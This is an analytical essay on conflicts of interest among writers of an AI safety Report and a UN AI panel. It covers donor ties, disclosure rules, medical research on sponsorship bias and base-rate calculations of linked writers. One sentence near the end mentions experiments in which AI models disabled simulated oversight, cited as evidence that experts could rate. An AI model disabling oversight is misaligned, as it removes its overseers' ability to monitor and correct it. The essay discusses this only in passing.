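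Under that rule, Kasirzadeh would have had to leave the Report's writing team or give up her job at Google DeepMind. Carina Prunkl and Nicole Wheeler, who work for public bodies in France and Britain, might have had to leave too. Yet most of the seven writers whose employers depend on safety philanthropy could probably have stayed, because the proposal's summary doesn't mention private donors. Morse and colleagues published the proposal through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which has received money from Jaan Tallinn's fund. The omission may reflect what governments were arguing about. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls wide agreement on keeping the panel independent of big technology companies and a bitter dispute over how much say governments should have.

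The field is also so small that excluding people with conflicts of interest would rule out many qualified experts. Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The UN accepted them and relies on disclosure and recusal to manage their conflicts.

### The dispute over the UN panel

The UN panel is the closest comparison for the Report because it does a similar job, shares a chair with it, and has already faced public argument about the interests of its members and funders.

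The argument began in July 2026, a week after the panel released its preliminary report. Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden noted that the panel had named its funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. But it hadn't published how much each gave, how much of that was money rather than help in kind, or what conditions were attached. It also hadn't published any member's declaration of interests. The researchers wrote that this was "not evidence of capture", but they objected that the panel was asking for trust that climate scientists had needed years of openness to earn.

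They wanted the panel to go further than publishing forms. They proposed that a standing committee decide when members must step aside and monitor the balance of opinion within each team of authors. They also wanted donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money could be matched to a particular piece of work, and asked for a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy agenda. The UN maintains that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings.

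By these standards the Report does better than the UN panel in several ways. DSIT published the value of both Mila contracts, £920,000 in total, and some of their terms. The Report marks company research with asterisks, which partly addresses another of the Umeå researchers' complaints, that the UN panel warned about developers assessing their own systems and then relied heavily on developers' evidence. The Report's rules also let government nominees record a named dissent, while the UN panel noted only that "no member endorses every point". The Report is weaker on its contributors' own interests. Neither body publishes declarations of interest, if the Report collects any, but the UN has at least said that its panel members must make them.

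The gaps in the UN's rules probably result more from difficult negotiations than from a wish for secrecy. Oweke writes that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague resolution, with no process for writing the panel's rules of procedure. Such disagreement doesn't excuse any gaps in the Report's rules, because a single government commissioned the Report and published a rulebook within about three months.

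In September the dispute moved from missing paperwork to particular donors. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the large AI companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN responded by acknowledging conflicts of interest.

Other public records support the general claim that such ties exist. The Omidyar Network, which helps fund the panel, announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic. That detail comes from a disclaimer that *The Guardian*, which also receives Omidyar money, added to a series of articles. *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026), published by the partisan American site BizPac Review, quotes the disclaimer, which doesn't give the size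 of the holding. Bengio provides another link through LawZero, whose founding donors include Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, which once gave OpenAI $30 million.

Neither connection shows that a donor changed a sentence of the panel's report. A foundation with Anthropic shares would presumably like the company to prosper, but it's far from obvious that paying for a report that dwells on catastrophic risk would help. The UN expects some experts to have conflicts and provides for recusal when they do, so its acknowledgement that conflicts exist may mean only that members completed their disclosure forms.

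The UN case shows why early disclosure matters for the Report. The UN assessed its members' interests before nominating them but did not publish the results, so a journalist could present the links as a discovery. If the UN had published the results in February, along with the safeguards it had agreed on, the same facts would have been much less newsworthy. The Report has not yet faced a similar investigation, although its Chair has the same laboratory and donors.

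A short note below the Umeå researchers' article discloses that one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and that their laboratory has grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. The editors add that their site, Tech Policy Press, has taken money from the Omidyar Network, one of the funders under criticism. Even with disclosures this brief, a reader of the opinion piece learns more about its authors' interests than a reader of the Report learns about those of most of its writers.

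### What one writer's declaration would contain

Malcolm Murray is a good example because he was one of the three chapter leads in 2026 and his employer's funding is partly public. The contributor list gives only his role and his employer, SaferAI. Suppose he had filled in a form covering the previous three years when he joined the 2026 team, and the Report had published it.

| Question on the form | What is already public | What his answer could add |
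|---|---|---|
| Current job | SaferAI, since September 2024 | Any second job or consulting work |
| Employer's main funders | At least $509,000 in recommended grants from Tallinn's fund since 2022 | Other donors, and Tallinn's share of SaferAI's income |
| Earlier posts | Gartner, then an affiliation with GovAI until August 2024 | Whether GovAI paid him |
| Payment for the Report | Mila had a contract to pay writers | Whether he took a fee |
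| Shares in AI companies | Nothing found | Any holdings, or a plain "none" |
| Employer's interest in the Report | SaferAI rates AI companies and reviewed the 2026 draft | Whether he left SaferAI's comments to a colleague |

Anyone could assemble most of the second column from grant lists and biographies in an afternoon. Few ministers or officials will do that, and they would have to repeat it for 32 other writers. A published form would put the facts in one place, and Murray himself would vouch for them.

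The most useful new fact would be Tallinn's share of SaferAI's income. If it were above half, Murray would move from the "probable" group to the "confirmed" one. If it were well below half and SaferAI's other money came from outside safety philanthropy, he would drop out of the count. If everyone disclosed the same information, the number of writers at organisations dependent on safety philanthropy would be a single figure instead of a range from four to ten.

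The answer about SaferAI's comments would matter more for the text, because SaferAI rates companies' safety practices and so has a stake in how a government-backed report describes them. Its employee may have been weighing its suggestions. Another chapter lead could easily have read those comments instead, and perhaps one did.

Readers could not learn from Murray's form what he thinks about AI risk, or whether Tallinn's money affected his views. His eight years in corporate risk research at Gartner might explain his outlook better than any grant. Readers could also make too much of the form, because a page of entries under "interests" can suggest wrongdoing even when every entry is ordinary.

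The forms would probably reveal most about people whose listed employers look unremarkable. A quick search shows that SaferAI works on AI risk and takes donors' money, but the listing "Carnegie Mellon University" gives no hint that Kasirzadeh also works for Google DeepMind. Andriushchenko's institute announced his grant only weeks before publication, so a form from the start of the project would have missed it. To catch such grants, the forms would need to cover pending applications and be updated shortly before publication.

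There are decent arguments for keeping some of this private. People may be franker on a form that only a committee will read, which favours the IPCC's approach on this point. Writers may not want strangers to know about a spouse's shares, and some would rather turn down a demanding and probably poorly paid job than publish their finances. The Report could address most of these concerns by asking for broad bands instead of exact sums and leaving family members' names out of the published version. It could also start with the nine senior writers and the Chair, who have the most control over the text.

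It would be harder to find someone to review the forms. Bengio picks the writers, so he would be judging his own choices, and he couldn't review his own form. AISI's staff would also be poorly placed to review them, because their institute funds LawZero. A small committee drawn from the Expert Advisory Panel would come closest to the IPCC's arrangement, since governments, not the Chair, choose the Panel's members. Those members would also have to declare their interests, especially Japan's nominee, who is Sony's chief technology officer.

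## What studies of conflicts of interest say about links like these

Readers could not tell from even complete declarations of interests how much a link to a donor affects what somebody writes. Medical researchers have been measuring similar effects for about 25 years, and they find that studies and reviews a company funds favour its own products somewhat more often than others do. There is much less evidence about donors with nothing to sell. It is also hard to tell whether money changes experts' opinions or goes to experts who already agree with the funder.

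*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence on professional judgement. A person can therefore have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong.

### Industry money in medicine

The best-known figures come from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Its *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

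Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.17 to 1.37. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. Company-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

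Poor methods don't seem to explain the gap. The company studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. That is arguably the most relevant finding for the Report, which summarizes other people's results, because a summary can favor one side even when the research behind it is sound.

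A second Cochrane review is a closer comparison because it looked at documents in which experts weigh evidence. *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) found 21 studies of whether experts with financial conflicts made more favourable recommendations.

| Kind of document | Documents compared | Times as likely to favour the product | 95% confidence interval |
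|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93–1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99–1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91–7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97–1.49 |

All four estimates are in the same direction, but each is compatible with no effect. Combining them gives 1.26, with an interval of 1.09 to 1.44, although the reviewers hadn't planned that analysis in advance. Fifteen of the 21 studies compared documents that may have differed in other ways, such as which drugs they covered. The review suggests that a modest effect is likely, but it doesn't establish the effect's size.

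The effect can be far larger when a sponsor's whole business is at risk. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero described a study of review articles on secondhand smoke. It found that reviews sponsored by the tobacco industry were almost 90 times more likely than other reviews to conclude that the smoke was not harmful.

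Newer work suggests that a funder's involvement matters more than its money. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined data from 2,725 trials and found no clear overall difference between commercially funded trials and the rest. But trials that the funder had probably influenced directly exaggerated the benefits of treatment by 12% on average. The researchers want others to confirm this, because it differs from earlier findings. If it holds more widely, it is mildly reassuring about the Report, since donors have no formal role in the text.

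The share of funding that comes from one source may matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. When companies paid the whole cost, 92% of trials favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% when companies shared the cost with others. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is a reason to treat an institute that depends on one kind of donor differently from a university with a single grant.

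The economist Tamar Oostrom isolated the effect of sponsorship in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024) by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer was involved in the trial.

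Most of that difference arose because trials favorable to the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The effect shrank after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. This suggests that donors could affect the Report without influencing any of its writers, and that counting the writers' links would not detect this. If donors pay for many studies of one danger and few of another, even an impartial team will find more to cite about the first.

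### Donors with nothing to sell

A drug company makes money when a trial favours its drug. A safety donor has no product, and the Report recommends no policies, so there is no obvious "favourable" result to count. But a foundation that expects catastrophe from AI may prefer to renew the grants of people who keep finding reasons to expect one.

The best evidence that belief alone can bias research comes from psychotherapy, where investigators often test the treatment they favour. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* covers 240 trials and found that treatments did better when the investigators favoured them (odds ratio 1.31, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). The effect was not significant for cognitive behavioural therapy. Belief is also not the only interest involved, because a therapist can build a career on a method.

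Investigators can introduce this bias without intending to. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* attributes it to people's tendency to believe in their own ideas, and cites research suggesting that people who accept that they may be biased can reduce the effect.

Researchers studying philanthropic funding of journalism interviewed people at foundations and the journalists they support, the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) reported. According to City, University of London, they found that foundation money changed how journalists understood, valued and carried out their work, even though few foundations tried to influence editorial decisions. A different group of researchers wrote in CJR that foundation funding had not pushed the journalists they studied towards or away from particular topics. The two findings are compatible,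 because a reporter can cover the same subjects and still come to see the job differently. Neither finding is much help in judging how a scientist reads evidence.

Research on interests outside industry is scarce. *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* describes analyses of such interests in that field as almost nonexistent, partly because experts seldom declare them and there is no agreed way to define or measure them. For AI, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists the influence of funding on safety and ethics research among its open questions. With so little research, the lack of proof that safety donors bias their grantees is not much reassurance that they don't, though it isn't evidence that they do.

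### Donors who own part of an AI company

Some safety donors have a commercial interest because they have invested in the companies whose products worry them. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is also an observer on its board, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Campos and Schiff recount that, before Anthropic existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the institute's lead donor, Peter Thiel, to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became the company's first investor.

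Much more of this money may be coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth, which the newsletter estimates could be $37.8 billion. They named no recipients, but the newsletter expects much of the money to pass through organisations close to effective altruism. It quotes a commenter who thought critics could easily portray the recipients as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". The pledge came only weeks before the 2026 edition, so it is a concern for later editions.

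A shareholder in an AI company loses money if governments restrict AI severely. A donor with shares might therefore prefer grantees who describe the risks as manageable, and that preference would counteract the donor's fear of catastrophe. By this argument, links to such donors should make the Report's account of the risks milder.

But the shares could also create the opposite incentive. Strict safety rules might cost a company less than its rivals if it had already invested heavily in safety, and warnings about a technology's power can help advertise it. Tallinn's donations, which favour slowing AI down, don't follow his financial interest in any simple way. One therefore can't safely infer the direction of any bias from a shareholding alone.

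A better test would be whether grantees are gentler on their donor's company than on its competitors. Almond, Du and Papp (2022) ran a somewhat similar test in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*. They used software to score the tone of more than a million sentences from 26 centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. Centres with heavy fossil-fuel funding wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewables. In a separate analysis of text that named companies, their reports and tweets were more positive when they mentioned their own funders.

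The energy centres closely resemble the Report writers' employers, because the donors support a whole institute and most of its reports are not peer reviewed. But the finding is disputed. Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Comments on Almond et al*, point out that the software scores the mood of a sentence and not its attitude to gas, so "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas" counts as favourable to gas. They had ChatGPT rescore 1,556 sentences from Columbia University's energy centre, and the positive share fell from 68% to 24%. They also note that, by the study's own results, the centres with less fossil-fuel money were more favourable towards oil.

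Bordoff works at the Columbia centre, which the study classed as fossil-funded, so he has an interest in the outcome. His objection to the software is still good, and anyone can check it. But the rescoring covers only one centre, so it doesn't show that the centres as a group are unbiased.

### Three explanations for the same pattern

Bordoff and Heal make another objection that applies directly to the Report. They say their centre studies markets and geopolitics, while many of the comparison centres work mainly on climate change, and that experts on different subjects would write differently about gas whoever paid them.

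If the Report's linked writers turned out to be more worried about catastrophe than their colleagues, the money might have changed their judgement, or donors might have picked people who were already worried. The worry and the money might also both come from expertise, because a person who spends years studying loss of control probably takes it seriously to begin with and has few places to apply for funding.

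Forensic psychologists have separated influence from selection. In American courts, experts hired by opposing sides tend to score the same offender differently. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, explain that lawyers might be choosing sympathetic experts (selection), or experts' judgments might be shifting towards the side that hired them (influence). It is impossible to tell from court records which explanation is right.

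For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, researchers paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same case files and misled them about which side they were working for. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so the experts' earlier opinions couldn't explain any difference. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations in some comparisons. In follow-up surveys, many knew the bias existed but didn't think they had it themselves.

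So a client can shift professional judgement within a single job. The shift might be smaller among the Report's writers, because an expert in a two-sided court case knows which answer the client wants, while a researcher with a general grant gets a weaker signal of what the funder wants. But the researcher may get that signal for years.

Funders also select what they support. Oostrom found that drug companies tended to sponsor trials of more effective drugs and to choose weaker drugs for comparison. Donors can skew a field even when they fund honest researchers, if they choose researchers who share one outlook. Those researchers publish more and become better known, so a chair who recruits the best-known researchers will hire more of them.

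Expertise is the most innocent explanation for these links, but expertise in AI safety is not fully separate from the donors, and some of the experts would not have become experts without them. Campos and Schiff describe how Open Philanthropy funded training for young researchers, fellowships and conferences, and helped create new organisations. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) likewise describes effective altruism as heavily influencing the field's direction.

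Medicine has the same difficulty. The 2020 Cochrane review includes one study of breast cancer screening guidelines. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, but the result is very uncertain because the study covered only 12 guidelines. Even a firm result would not show whether radiologists favour screening because it gives them work or because they understand it.

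Researchers could test the three explanations by following people who applied for the same safety grants. The fairest comparison would be between those who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one.

| Explanation | Views before the decision | Views some years later |
|---|---|---|
| Money changes judgement | Much the same in both groups | Grant winners are more worried than those who missed out |
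| Donors pick people who agree | Winners are already more worried | The gap stays about the same |
| Expertise produces both | Much the same in both groups | Both groups are more worried than non-specialists, with little gap between them |

Funders hold most of the records that such a study would need. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 may also provide a partial test. It eliminated about $32 million a year in AI safety grants, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and researchers lost that money for reasons unrelated to their opinions. If funding had been sustaining their worry about AI, that worry should have faded relative to that of researchers whose donors stayed solvent. ChatGPT came out the same month and changed many people's minds about AI, but it would have affected both groups.

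Bengio's team could run a simpler test of whether the links predict anything about the Report. It could give linked and unlinked specialists the same anonymized findings, such as the experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight, and ask how strong each one is as evidence of danger. If the two groups' answers didn't differ, there would be less reason to worry about the links.

### How many linked writers chance would produce

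A count of links is also hard to interpret without knowing how common such links are among the people who could have been chosen. Suppose that 30% of qualified researchers had links to safety philanthropy, a number invented for illustration.

A team of 33 drawn at random would then contain 33 × 0.3, or about 10, linked members on average. The standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is the square root of 33 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 2.6. Ten linked writers would therefore be unremarkable, but 20 would be almost four standard deviations above the average. A random draw would produce 20 or more only about once in 4,000 teams.

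The 2026 team has at least 12 members with known links, and whether that is surprising depends almost entirely on the invented number:

| Assumed share of qualified researchers with links | Average in a team of 33 | Standard deviation | Chance of 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.7 | About 1 in 21,000 |
| 20% | 6.6 | 2.3 | 2% |
| 30% | 9.9 | 2.6 | 27% |
| 50% | 16.5 | 2.9 | 96% |

The count of twelve is also a minimum, because it leaves out the careers of 17 writers. If five of them had links too, the total would rise from 12 to 17, and the chance of at least that many at a 30% share would be under 1%.

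Choosing the group after seeing the results can easily produce a striking number. If each writer had a 30% chance of having links, the chance that all five lead writers and chapter leads would have them is about one in 400. If the group also includes the four core writers, none of whom has a confirmed link, the chance that at least five of the nine would have links is about 10%.

A chair also doesn't recruit at random. Writers recommend colleagues, and colleagues often have the same donors. If the team had consisted of pairs in which either both writers were linked or neither was, the standard deviation of the number of linked writers would rise to about 3.7. Twenty linked writers would then be less surprising, though still unusual.

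Measured rates for other kinds of link vary widely. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that large technology companies had funded 10% of papers at top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, which is a share of papers rather than people. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) identified undisclosed industry affiliations for five of the 17 people (29%) who wrote an article on AI policy, but this was a single article that the critics had picked to illustrate the problem.

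Medicine has better figures. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* found that 135 of 254 authors of Danish guidelines (53%) had conflicts of interest. The share ranged from 0% to 100% across guidelines, and among medical societies it was as low as 14%, for anaesthesiology and intensive care, so a single rate for doctors would have been a poor guide to any of these groups.

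The same is probably true of AI researchers. Labour economists are less likely to have applied to a safety donor than people who test models for deception, so a fair calculation would use a different share for each speciality. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of specialists in loss of control had links and 20% of everyone else did. A team with eight such specialists would have about 11 linked members on average, even if the selection didn't favour people with links. Base rates can't settle whether a report on AI needs eight specialists in loss of control, because that is a judgement about the report's subject.
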